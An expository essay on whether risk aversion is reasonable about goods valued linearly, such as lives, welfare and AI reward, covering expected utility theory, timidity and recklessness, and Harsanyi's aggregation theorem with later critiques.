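# Risk aversion about goods that are valued linearly: lives, welfare and reward

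## Linear goods, risk, and where risk aversion can enter

Risk aversion is the preference for a sure amount over a gamble that yields the same amount on average. Economists developed the idea for money, which usually matters less to a person the more of it she has, so an even chance of winning or losing £5,000 is a bad bet for most people. Other goods do not seem to lose value in this way. When a rescue team has saved ninety-nine people, the hundredth life seems no less important than the first.

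A good is linear if each further unit adds the same value, however much there already is. Lives saved are the plainest example, and many philosophers treat well-being (or welfare, meaning how good a person's life is for that person) as another. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe the most natural form of utilitarianism as the view that improving *n* lives by a given amount is *n* times as good as improving one life by that amount. Researchers who build learning agents usually add up rewards, the numerical scores for an agent's actions, in the same way. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether someone who values a good linearly can still reasonably be risk-averse about it. Part of the difficulty is that risk aversion can enter her reasoning at several points, with different consequences at each.

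In the running example, a hundred people are in danger, and a planner can attempt one of two rescues. Option S saves 40 of them for sure. Option G saves all 100 with probability one half and otherwise saves nobody.

### Averages and certainty equivalents

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. S has an expected value of 40 lives, and G has an expected value of 50. A risk-neutral planner is indifferent between a gamble and its expected value for sure, so she ranks the options by expected value and chooses G. A risk-averse planner prefers 50 lives for sure to G.

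Mild risk aversion is not enough to make her prefer S, which saves ten fewer people than G on average. She prefers S only if her certainty equivalent for G, the sure number of lives she finds exactly as good as the gamble, is below 40. For the risk-neutral planner it is 50. Economists call the gap between the average and the certainty equivalent the risk premium. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines it, for income, as the most a person would give up to avoid the risk. In the rescue case the premium is measured in lives, and a planner who prefers S has a premium of more than ten.

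### Expected utility theory

Most of the argument about S and G either works within expected utility theory or challenges it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (reasoning about the means to one's ends) and lists risk aversion among four challenges to it. The theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, called axioms, chooses as if maximising such an average. Stefánsson sets out five such axioms in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

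Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. Someone who violates transitivity will accept a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with, but less money. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Many people resist this axiom because they think no chance of winning £10 could justify any risk of death, but Stefánsson points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped. A fourth axiom, reduction, requires that only the final probabilities matter, however many draws produce them.

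The fifth axiom, independence, is the most important. If a person finds one gamble at least as good as another, she must still do so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Suppose that the planner prefers S to G, and then learns that a storm will stop either rescue with probability one half. She must still prefer S, although she is now choosing between a half chance of saving 40 and a quarter chance of saving 100, because the storm affects both options equally. Independence also allows each outcome to contribute its own term to the sum, whatever else might have happened.

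People often violate it. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose £2,400 for sure over a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. The second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of nothing mixed into each option. Stefánsson reports that most economists take such choices as a reason to amend the theory as a description of behaviour but still accept it as a standard of rational choice, while a number of philosophers think the choices are reasonable.

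The axioms also provide a way to measure utility. We can set the utility of saving nobody at 0 and the utility of saving all 100 at 1. The planner's utility for saving 40 is then the probability p at which she finds saving 40 for sure exactly as good as a gamble that saves all 100 with probability p and nobody otherwise. For someone who treats lives linearly, p is 0.4. For someone who prefers S to G, p must be above 0.5, so the first 40 lives account for more than half of the utility of saving all 100. The result is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and the planner's preferences determine everything about it except its zero and its unit.

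A function like this, in which each further unit adds less than the one before, is called concave. Stefánsson stresses that the theory requires people to be risk-neutral about utility but allows them to be risk-averse about lives or money. Within the theory, then, a preference for S has to be represented by a curved utility function. The square root is a convenient one to experiment with.

### A curve on each part

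Suppose two outcomes are both certain. Two people have welfare levels of 1 and 16 in the first, and 8 and 8 in the second. A planner who adds up welfare prefers the first, by 17 to 16. A planner who takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding prefers the second, by 2.83 + 2.83 = 5.66 to 1 + 4 = 5. Because neither outcome involves risk, the square root here expresses a view about distribution, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism.

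This curve does not justify choosing S in the rescue either. If each of the hundred would have welfare *w* after a rescue and zero otherwise, the sum of the square roots is the number of survivors times √*w*, which is still linear in the number of survivors. S yields 40√*w* and G yields 50√*w* on average, so the planner still takes G.

She could instead treat all the lives together as one part, alongside some other good, and apply the curve only to that part. Suppose she adds the square root of the number of lives saved to the number of wetlands restored, so that one wetland is worth as much to her as the first life. Now she prefers S to G, by 6.32 to 5. But she also scores a sure 100 lives at 10, the same as a sure 81 lives and one wetland, so she is indifferent between saving 19 more people and restoring one wetland. That trade involves no risk, and nobody who thinks lives are a linear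 good can accept it.

### A curve on the total

To avoid this, the planner can add everything up first and apply the curve to the sum. A bigger total always has a bigger square root, so she ranks all sure totals as a linear planner does. If she counts a wetland the same as a life, she prefers 100 lives to 81 lives and two wetlands, because 100 is more than 83. Only her choices under risk change. S is worth √40 ≈ 6.32 and G is worth half of √100, which is 5, so she takes S. Her certainty equivalent for G is 25 lives. Beckstead and Thomas call this "pure" risk aversion, meaning aversion to risk in value itself and not merely in the quantity of some good. Others call it intrinsic risk aversion.

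It is hard to know who should be counted in the total. Suppose that 10,000 other people are safe whatever the planner does. If the total includes them, S gives √10,040 ≈ 100.20, while G gives the average of √10,100 and √10,000, which is about 100.25, so she switches to G. She would switch with far fewer people already safe, choosing S when there are 22 and G when there are 23.

The reason is that the curve is almost straight along any short stretch far from zero. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, gave economists a measure of how risk-averse a utility function is at each point: the rate at which the slope falls, divided by the slope itself. For small gambles, the risk premium is roughly half this measure times the variance of the gamble (the average squared distance from the mean, which is 2,500 for G). The square root has a measure of 1/(2*x*) at a total of *x*.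 With 10,000 people in the background, the premium is therefore about 0.06 of a life, compared with 25 lives for the planner with no background.

The planner violates separability, the condition that the ranking of options should not depend on people or amounts that the options leave unchanged. How much this matters depends on the size of the background population, which *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) defines as the people, at each level of welfare, who will exist whatever the agent chooses. A choice with far-reaching effects leaves a small background population, while a local choice may leave one that includes nearly everyone. A rescue of a hundred people is a very local choice. If the planner's total includes the eight billion or so people now alive, her premium for G drops below a ten-millionth of a life. A square root on the total therefore gives no support to S in the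 actual world, although it seemed to in theory.

### Exponential utility

A fixed background makes no difference to the choice for one family of curves, exponential utility. Its formula is u(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*ax*), where *a* > 0 sets the strength of the risk aversion. With *a* = 0.01, S is worth 0.330 and G is worth 0.316, so the planner chooses S. Her certainty equivalent for G is about 38 lives. With 100 people already safe in the background, the figures are 0.753 and 0.748, so she still chooses S. A background of *b* lives multiplies the amount by which each option falls short of 1 by the same factor, exp(−*ab*), so the order of the options cannot change. An uncertain background makes no difference either, provided that it is statistically independent of the gamble.

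Pratt's measure for this function is *a* at every point, hence its other name, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The property has made it attractive as a rule for public decisions. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026)

An econometric paper on choosing policies for a cautious planner covers this form but excludes the family that includes the square root. That family violates translation invariance, which requires that adding a fixed amount to every outcome raise a gamble's value by exactly that amount. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends constant absolute risk aversion for AI agents.

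Within expected utility theory, only linear and exponential utility functions leave the planner's choices unchanged whenever every result grows by the same amount *b*. If the choices don't change, u(*x* + *b*) ranks gambles just as u(*x*) does, and two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. So u(*x* + *b*) must equal u(*x*) times a positive number, plus a constant, where both depend only on *b*. Moving *b* lives along the curve therefore multiplies its slope by the same factor from any starting point. If that factor is 1, the function is a straight line; otherwise it is exponential.

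That sketch assumes a smooth curve. Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes*, reached the same result without that assumption. He asked at what probability *p* a person would exchange an amount for a gamble that adds *h* with probability *p* and otherwise subtracts *h*. If, for each *h*, the answer is the same at every starting amount, her utility is linear (when *p* is one half) or exponential (otherwise). His proof fixes the function at three equally spaced amounts and then repeatedly halves the spacing. Harvey remarked that the amounts could be something other than money, such as extra days of life in normal health or a sum of several components.

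The drawback of this stability is that additional lives soon add almost nothing to utility. Exponential utility never reaches 1, however many people survive, and with *a* = 0.01 a sure 1,000 lives already has a utility of 0.99995. A 99.99% chance of saving a billion has an expected utility of 0.9999, so the planner prefers the sure thousand. She also prefers a sure 40 lives to a 32% chance of saving any number, however large.

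With a smaller *a*, the problem arises only at larger numbers of lives, but *a* can't be much smaller. She prefers S to G only if *a* is above about 0.0082, and even at that value she prefers a sure 1,000 lives to a 99.9% chance of a billion. Anyone who accepts expected utility theory and prefers S to G against every fixed background is therefore committed to choices like this.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, in some cases, no increase in the size of a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. They call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff, it prefers an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. They prove that every theory is timid, reckless or intransitive. Exponential utility is timid. Square-root utility has no upper limit and is reckless: a planner who uses it gives up S for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a little over 40 trillion people.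 The linear planner is also reckless and gives up S for the same chance of saving a little over 40 million.

They argue against timidity with a sequence of raffles. The first gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. In the second, the winning ticket saves 10,000, except that the mechanism fails one time in a hundred and then saves 999. In the third it saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on for a thousand steps, until failure saves nobody. Each step looks like an obvious improvement, because if the ticket wins, it almost certainly saves about ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Yet a timid planner must refuse some step. With *a* = 0.01 she refuses the second, because she won't accept saving one fewer person in the rare failure in exchange for saving 90,000 more in the usual case. This is hard to reconcile with valuing every life equally.

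Even with exponential utility, a choice can depend on background events that the planner cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas describe cases in which uncertainty about distant events is correlated with the gamble at hand. Suppose that 1,000 people in another galaxy will either all survive or all die, with equal probability, whatever the planner does. She can back one of two projects. The first saves a billion people here in exactly the cases where the distant thousand survive. The second saves 1,000 people here with a probability of one in 10,000, always in cases where the distant thousand die. With *a* = 0.01 she backs the second, because it adds 0.0001 to her expected utility and the first adds only 0.00002. Without the distant thousand she would back the first, which would add 0.5, while the second would still add 0.0001.

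Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, similarly objects that anyone who refuses to give up a modest sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one will have rankings that depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be tolerable, but they object to how dramatic these violations are.

### Two places outside the total

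A planner can also be cautious without applying a concave function to lives or to their sum. She may give the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant. If she counts a half chance as a quarter, G is worth 25 lives to her and she takes S. Or she may apply a concave function to the difference she makes, measured from what would have happened without her, so that the people who are safe anyway cancel out.

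### What the curve means

A concave function of the total is still the standard way to represent a preference for S, but it is disputed whether the concavity means that the hundredth life is worth less than the first or only that the chooser dislikes risk. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that they value money linearly, one of whom accepts an even bet of £100 while the other turns it down. Critics of expected utility theory think that such a pair is possible and that the theory misdescribes the cautious one, because it can represent her refusal only by giving further pounds less value. Similarly, if the planner's square root measures what lives are worth, the hundredth is worth about a twentieth of the first, and she does not value lives linearly. If it measures only her attitude to gambling, all hundred lives may count equally. Both readings fit every choice she makes between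 gambles.

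## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for risk neutrality about total welfare

A planner's choices between gambles don't settle what her curve means, but they affect the hundred people in danger, each of whom faces a gamble too. Suppose the planner would choose the 40 survivors under option S by lot. Each person then has a 40% chance of living under S and a 50% chance under G, so G is the better gamble for each of them. A planner who chooses S gives all hundred people a worse prospect, and nobody else gains.

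In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used considerations of this kind to derive a general theorem connecting the ranking an observer makes on behalf of a whole society with the rankings of its members. The theorem leaves the observer very little room for risk aversion about total welfare.

### The theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles in line with expected utility theory, and so has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. He assumed the same about society's ranking, meaning the observer's. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which requires society to find two gambles equally good if every person does. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, writes this as *u* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ* +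 *b*, where *uᵢ* is the utility of person *i* and *aᵢ* is her weight.

Pareto indifference does not require the weights to be positive. A society that ranked gambles by the negative of the sum of utilities would satisfy it. Mongin shows that no weight can be negative if society must find one gamble at least as good as another whenever every person does. If society must also prefer the first gamble whenever everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person prefers it, all the weights are positive.

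Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, start from this stronger principle. They follow the philosopher John Broome in reading the theorem as about what is good for each person, not what each person prefers. The distinction matters in the rescue because some of the hundred may find the thought of nobody surviving so terrible that they would vote for S, even though G gives each of them a better chance of living.

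### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example of dividing fruit between two people, Ann and Bob. The same steps work if Ann and Bob are in danger and each may die, survive with an injury or survive unharmed. On each person's scale, dying has a utility of 0 and surviving unharmed a utility of 1. Ann finds surviving with the injury as good as a 90% chance of surviving unharmed and a 10% chance of dying, so its utility for her is 0.9. For Bob it is 0.6.

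Society's utility runs from 0, if both die, to 1, if both survive unharmed. Let *w* be its utility if Ann survives unharmed and Bob dies, and *v* its utility if Bob survives unharmed and Ann dies. We want to find *x*, its utility if both survive with injuries.

Suppose first that Ann survives injured and Bob dies. Ann finds this exactly as good as her 90% chance of surviving unharmed, and Bob dies in either case, so both are indifferent between the two. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent too. The gamble gives society a utility of *w* with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the outcome in which Ann survives injured and Bob dies has a social utility of 0.9*w*. By the same reasoning, the outcome in which Bob survives injured and Ann dies has a social utility of 0.6*v*.

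Now compare two coin tosses. In the linked toss, both survive with injuries on heads and both die on tails. In the split toss, on heads Ann survives injured and Bob dies, and on tails the reverse happens. In both tosses, each of them has a half chance of surviving injured, so the tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and society must be indifferent between them. The linked toss is worth ½*x* to society, and the split toss is worth ½(0.9*w*) + ½(0.6*v*). Therefore *x* = 0.9*w* + 0.6*v*. The same argument works for any other numbers, so society's utility is always *w* times Ann's utility plus *v* times Bob's.

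The proof assumes that any fate for Ann can be combined with any fate for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but did not state it until 1992. They think it is harmless, because ethical theory can consider cases that are merely possible. Mathematicians can also prove the theorem without it, but the algebra is harder and the weights are no longer unique.

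If the survivors would be unharmed, the linked toss saves both Ann and Bob or neither, while the split toss always saves exactly one of them. A planner who cares equally about Ann and Bob and is risk-averse about the number of lives saved prefers the split toss. This preference violates Pareto indifference, because Ann and Bob each have the same chance of survival in both tosses, which differ only in whether their fates are linked.

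### Equal weights

So far *w* could be 0.9 and *v* could be 0.1, and society would count Ann nine times as heavily as Bob. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If death is equally bad for Ann and Bob, and surviving unharmed is equally good for them, then saving only Ann is as good as saving only Bob. So *w* equals *v*, and since they add up to 1, each is one half.

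This step requires us to compare how well off different people are, which the weighted theorem does not. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if she made such comparisons, whether or not the facts support them. The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection. Harsanyi considers only one set of utility functions, so the weights might change whenever people's preferences do, and a requirement of equal treatment across such changes cannot be applied. Mongin answered this with a version of the theorem in which the same weights apply to every possible set of utility functions. He needs one further premise, that society's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two options.

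### Why the theorem favours G

With equal weights, and with a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying, G is worth 50 and S is worth 40. The square-root planner prefers S. Her certainty equivalent for G is 25 lives, so she would even prefer to save 26 people chosen by lot, which gives each person a 26% chance of living instead of the 50% chance under G.

Milder risk aversion leads to the same kind of conflict. A planner who is even slightly risk-averse about the number of lives saved prefers 50 lives for sure to G. Suppose she chooses the 50 by lot, and the whole rescue has a tiny probability of failing. If she accepts continuity and this probability is small enough, she still prefers the rescue to G. But each person's chance of living is then slightly below the 50% that G gives them, so G is better for everyone.

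The hundred people's own attitudes to risk make no difference here, because each of them either lives or dies, and anyone who would rather live is better off with a higher chance of living. Sen also objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being. That does not help S either, because any scale that puts living above dying gives the same ranking.

Attitudes to risk do matter when there are more than two possible fates, and society then adopts its members' attitudes. If everyone would rather have a sure £23,000 than an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000, a society that adds up their utilities also prefers the sure amount for all of them. The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* interprets Pareto indifference to mean that the group takes on its members' risk aversion and adds none of its own.

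The unanimity disappears if everyone knows in advance which 40 people S would save. Choosing G over S would then lower those 40 people's chance of survival from 1 to one half and raise the other 60 people's chance from 0 to one half. But an impartial planner thinks that saving these 40 is as good as saving any other 40. If she also accepts independence, she must think it as good as saving 40 people chosen by lot. So if she prefers S with known survivors to G, she must also prefer S with a lottery to G, even though S with a lottery is worse for everyone.

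Some people still feel that a planner should avoid the outcome in which everybody dies. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010), Fleurbaey suspects that this feeling comes from a worry about later generations, who might never exist if a whole generation perished. If so, the calculation should include them, which makes the expected loss of life under G larger. That would be a reason to choose S, but not to be risk-averse about the total. Following Ralph Keeney, he also points out that avoiding catastrophes concentrates the risk on some people, which is hard to reconcile with treating people equally.

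### Fair chances

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond questioned the theorem's assumption that society's preferences should satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one of them can have, and we can either give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the prize, independence implies that the coin toss is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

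This view is natural, but it does not support choosing S over G. Diamond's followers apply their concern for equality to people's expected utilities. Everyone has a 50% chance under G and a 40% chance under S with a lottery, so each option treats people equally, and G gives them a higher chance. If everyone knows who the 40 are, S looks even worse, because the other 60 people have no chance at all.

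The view has other awkward consequences. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either benefit people at high latitudes and harm people in the tropics, or do the reverse. Suppose each group has a welfare level of 5 now, and the change will leave one group at 9 and the other at 1, with equal probability either way. Each group's expected welfare is still 5, so someone who looks only at expectations thinks the change does no harm. But if she cares about equality, she knows she will regret it whichever group gains.

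Other critics have asked why we should not toss the coin again once Ann has won, since that would restore Bob's chance. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that a planner can take into account that Bob has already had his chance. Fleurbaey would instead describe the outcomes in Diamond's example more fully. If it matters that Bob had a fair chance, then losing after a fair toss is better for him than losing without one, and his utilities should reflect that. Once they do, society can prefer the toss without violating independence. A defender of S could not use the same approach so easily, since it isn't clear what anyone in the rescue gains from exactly 40 people surviving.

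### Judging final outcomes

Fleurbaey gives up part of the Pareto principle because he wants society to care about equality. Equality makes no difference to Harsanyi's sum, in which a total of 10 is equally good whether two people have 5 each or one has all 10. Fleurbaey therefore keeps the principle only where there is no risk, or where everyone is certain to end up as well off as everyone else. He also requires a form of dominance: if one option has a better result than another in every possible state of the world, it is better. An omniscient adviser who shared the planner's values would recommend that option whatever the facts were, so the planner can choose it without knowing them.

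These conditions imply that the planner ranks options by the expected value of what economists call the equally distributed equivalent. In each state of the world, this is the level of welfare that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it.

In the rescue, everyone lives or everyone dies under G, so the equivalent is 1 or 0, and its expected value is 0.5. Under S, 40 people have a welfare level of 1 and 60 have 0, whatever happens. A planner who doesn't care about equality puts the equivalent at 0.4, and one who does puts it lower. If she averages the square roots of people's welfare and squares the result, she gets 0.4² = 0.16. Fleurbaey's rule therefore favours G by more than Harsanyi's does. With the square root, it also prefers a 30% chance of saving everyone to saving 40 people for sure. Concern about inequality makes this planner risk-seeking about the number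 of lives, because everyone dying creates no inequality.

A planner who accepts Fleurbaey's conditions can prefer S only if she thinks 40 survivors and 60 deaths are better than everyone having a sure welfare level of 0.5, which amounts to a preference for inequality. The planner who applies a square root to total welfare ranks these the other way, scoring the equal world at √50 ≈ 7.07 and the 40 survivors at √40 ≈ 6.32. She prefers S because she violates the restricted Pareto principle. Suppose a third option leaves all hundred people alive but so badly injured that each finds it only as good as a 30% chance of surviving unharmed. She scores this at √30 ≈ 5.48 and G at 5, so she prefers it to G, although G is better for everyone and both options are certain to leave everyone equally well off.

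Fleurbaey's rule violates separability. If 900 other people are safe whatever the planner does, then with the square root, a 30% chance of saving all hundred scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.867, while saving 40 for sure scores 0.94² ≈ 0.884. The planner now switches to the sure rescue because of people her choice does not affect. Under this rule, she may also need to know how well off people were in ancient times before she can choose a policy for the living. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that if the welfare of the dead must not count, the rule has to be Harsanyi's sum or a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows every degree of concern for equality only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

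### People who differ about risk

Harsanyi's sum raises another problem when people have different attitudes to risk. It uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which depend on people's attitudes to gambling. So the importance of an extra £1,000 for Ann, compared with an extra £1,000 for Bob, depends on those attitudes even if neither faces any risk. Many economists compare people's situations without any information about their attitudes to risk. In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) prove that this practice conflicts with two principles that seem hard to deny.

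Statewise dominance requires that if Ann would be at least as well off as Bob however things turned out, her prospect is at least as good as his. Their Pareto principle requires us to rank any one person's prospects by that person's own expected utility. The third principle, which underlies the common practice, is that two people who rank sure outcomes in the same way are equally well off when they receive the same sure outcome, however they feel about risk.

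Suppose Ann and Bob both simply want more money, but Ann is cautious and Bob is risk-neutral. Bob finds an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000 exactly as good as £25,000 for sure, while Ann prefers the sure £25,000. If both took the gamble and it turned out the same way, they would have the same income and so be equally well off. By dominance, the gamble is therefore as good for Ann as for Bob. The sure £25,000 is also as good for Ann as for Bob. Since the two options are equally good for Bob, they must be equally good for Ann. But she prefers the sure amount, so the three principles contradict each other.

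If we give up dominance, we can compare people by their certainty equivalents. Suppose Ann faces an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000, and Bob faces an even chance of £9,000 or £37,000. Ann has a square-root utility function, so her certainty equivalent is £22,500. Bob is risk-neutral, so his is £23,000. Bob counts as better off, although Ann will have more money whichever way things turn out. Fleurbaey and Zuber think giving up dominance is the least attractive option. It could lead a government to plan an education programme that makes the next generation less risk-averse but poorer in every possible outcome, and then to cancel the programme once the outcome is known.

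We could instead stop deferring to people's attitudes to risk and use one standard utility function for everyone who ranks sure outcomes alike. That would overstate how well off a very cautious person is when facing a large danger. Or we could accept that attitudes to risk affect how well off people are even when there is no risk, so that a cautious person who has been lucky is worse off than a bold person with the same luck. Harsanyi's sum commits us to something like this. Fleurbaey and Zuber regard both positions as reasonable. They also extend the contradiction to whole societies, using the Pareto principle only where everyone shares the same fate.

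None of this affects the comparison of S and G. When each person can only live or die, people can't differ in their attitudes to risk, and everyone prefers G for the same reason.

### Without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that rejecting expected utility theory, for the planner or for the people she is trying to help, does less to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion than one would expect. They start with a single ranking of prospects that specifies when one person's gamble is at least as good for her as another person's is for him. The ranking must be transitive, but it may violate completeness, continuity and independence.

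Three axioms connect the individual ranking with society's ranking. Anteriority requires that two options be equally good if they give each person the same prospect. Reduction to prospects requires society to rank options as the individual ranking does when each option guarantees that everyone ends up equally well off. Under two-stage anonymity, swapping people's places in only one branch of a gamble makes the gamble neither better nor worse. Diamond would reject two-stage anonymity, since it makes a sure prize for Ann just as good as a coin toss between Ann and Bob.

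Only one social ranking satisfies all three axioms. It compares options by their average prospect, the gamble a person would face if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the population. Harsanyi had used the same idea in a separate 1953 argument, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has since used it to defend a more cautious rule.

The proof replaces an option with a lottery over every way of reassigning people to places in it. By two-stage anonymity, the lottery is exactly as good as the original option, and everyone in the lottery faces the average prospect. By anteriority, the lottery is also exactly as good as an option in which everyone faces that prospect and shares the same fate. By reduction to prospects, the individual ranking of average prospects then determines the ranking of the original options.

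In the rescue, the average prospect is a 50% chance of living under G and a 40% chance under S, whether or not the planner draws the 40 by lot. G is therefore better on any view of individual prospects on which a higher chance of living is better, including views that distort probabilities. A planner who prefers S must reject one of the axioms, and if she cares only about the number of survivors, she must reject anteriority. She thinks it matters how people's fates are correlated, even though the correlation doesn't change anyone's chances. Whether she or Harsanyi is right depends mainly on whether she can justify this.

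When the ranking of individual prospects does violate independence, society's ranking can violate the Pareto principle. The Allais choices described earlier provide an example, if what people choose there is also better for them. Suppose that in a population of 100, 66 people receive nothing whatever we do, and we can give each of the other 34 either £2,400 for sure or a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500. The sure amount is better for all 34. But the average prospect is then a 34% chance of £2,400, whereas with the gamble it is a 33% chance of £2,500, which is better. Society therefore prefers the gamble, which is worse for 34 people and better for nobody.

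McCarthy and colleagues prove that this connection is general. Given their axioms, an independence condition on individual prospects is essentially equivalent to a matching Pareto condition on society. If the individual ranking satisfies expected utility theory, their rule is Harsanyi's unweighted sum. They also show that, under some common assumptions, society must maximise expected total utility if its ranking respects stochastic dominance. A ranking respects stochastic dominance if it treats one gamble as at least as good as another whenever, for every level of outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well.

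### An AI that acts for humanity

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI that acts on behalf of everyone. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The author assumes that the AI and every person satisfy expected utility theory, and that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. The AI must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, and if its designers add a separate term for equality, it may do things that all of humanity opposes. One reader pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, whereas a powerful AI could create or change people, and the author added this assumption to the post. Another noted that people may assign different probabilities to the same events, and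 the author replied that the AI could use its own, better estimates. The most interesting objection concerned bargaining. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning a war over it. Both would prefer an AI that tosses a fair coin to a war, but if the AI were certain to make one product, the agent who wanted the other would prefer the war. An AI that must leave neither of them worse off has to prefer the coin toss to both sure outcomes, which no expected utility maximiser can do. Someone suggested tossing the coin first and then building whichever AI it selects, but the critic answered that such an AI would not represent what the two agents jointly want. The question matters in practice, since *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes current training methods as already compressing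 people's conflicting judgments into a single numerical reward.

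## Whether utility measures well-being

In the two-person proof, Ann found surviving with an injury as good as a 90% chance of surviving unharmed, while Bob put the figure at 60%. The injury might be worse for Bob, for example because he plays the piano for a living. Or it may be equally bad for both, leaving each with a life 60% as good as an unharmed one, and Ann may be less willing to gamble with her life. Expected utility theory is consistent with both explanations. It derives the utilities 0.9 and 0.6 from the risks that Ann and Bob would accept, and it doesn't require any particular relationship between those numbers and how good their lives would be.

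Harsanyi's theorem adds up these utilities, so its support for risk neutrality about total welfare depends on which kind of explanation is right. Suppose a third option would certainly save all hundred people but leave each with an injury that makes life 40% as good. If an unharmed life counts as one unit of well-being, this option yields 40 units for sure, and G yields an even chance of 100 units or none, the same totals as in the original choice. But all hundred people may prefer the sure total, because each may give the injured life a utility above one half. In that case the Pareto principle requires the planner to take 40 units for sure over an average of 50. Harsanyi's premises still favour G over S, so they rule out caution about the number of survivors, but they allow caution about well-being when everyone affected shares that caution.

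### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare instead of their expected wealth. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, give the example of a sure billion dollars, which most of us would prefer to an even chance of two billion because the first billion buys much more that matters to us than the second would. On Bernoulli's view, people are cautious about money only because each extra dollar adds less to their well-being, and they are neutral about risk in well-being itself.

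In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome gave the name Bernoulli's hypothesis to the claim that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected well-being. If it is true, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a linear function of well-being. Harsanyi took this for granted. According to Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026), he treated risk aversion as a by-product of diminishing marginal welfare, not as a separate disposition.

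Broome's main argument that utility measures well-being is about what we mean by an amount of good. Suppose Ann says that an injury would make her life a tenth less valuable. She may mean only that she would accept up to a 10% risk of death to avoid it. If talk of amounts of good gets its meaning from how we weigh possible benefits against possible harms, then utility measures well-being, because an amount of well-being is just the weight it gets in such choices. Harsanyi's theorem adds some support, since in it the same numbers weigh benefits across possible outcomes for one person and across people.

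Broome's argument is weakest in claiming that amounts of good get their meaning only from how we weigh chances. We could ask Ann how many of 40 injured years she would give up to live the rest unharmed. If she would give up at most 16, then 24 unharmed years are as good to her as 40 injured ones, and the injured life is 60% as good as an unharmed life of the same length. This method involves no gamble, but the 60% figure assumes that each year counts equally. A defender of Broome can reply that this assumption also needs a justification, and that weighing years is no more fundamental than weighing chances.

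The theorem does not depend on any particular account of well-being, so it leaves the unit of measurement open. According to a forum summary of work by McCarthy and colleagues, it is compatible even with objective accounts based on resources or capabilities, provided that comparisons of uncertain lives satisfy the expected utility axioms.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

As Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), Harsanyi constructed his social welfare function from the decision theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern had recently published. Amartya Sen in the 1970s and the economist John Weymark in 1991 asked what that theory had to do with well-being. Many functions rank a person's sure outcomes correctly. The von Neumann–Morgenstern function is special only because its expected values also rank her gambles correctly, which is no reason to think it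 measures how good her life is.

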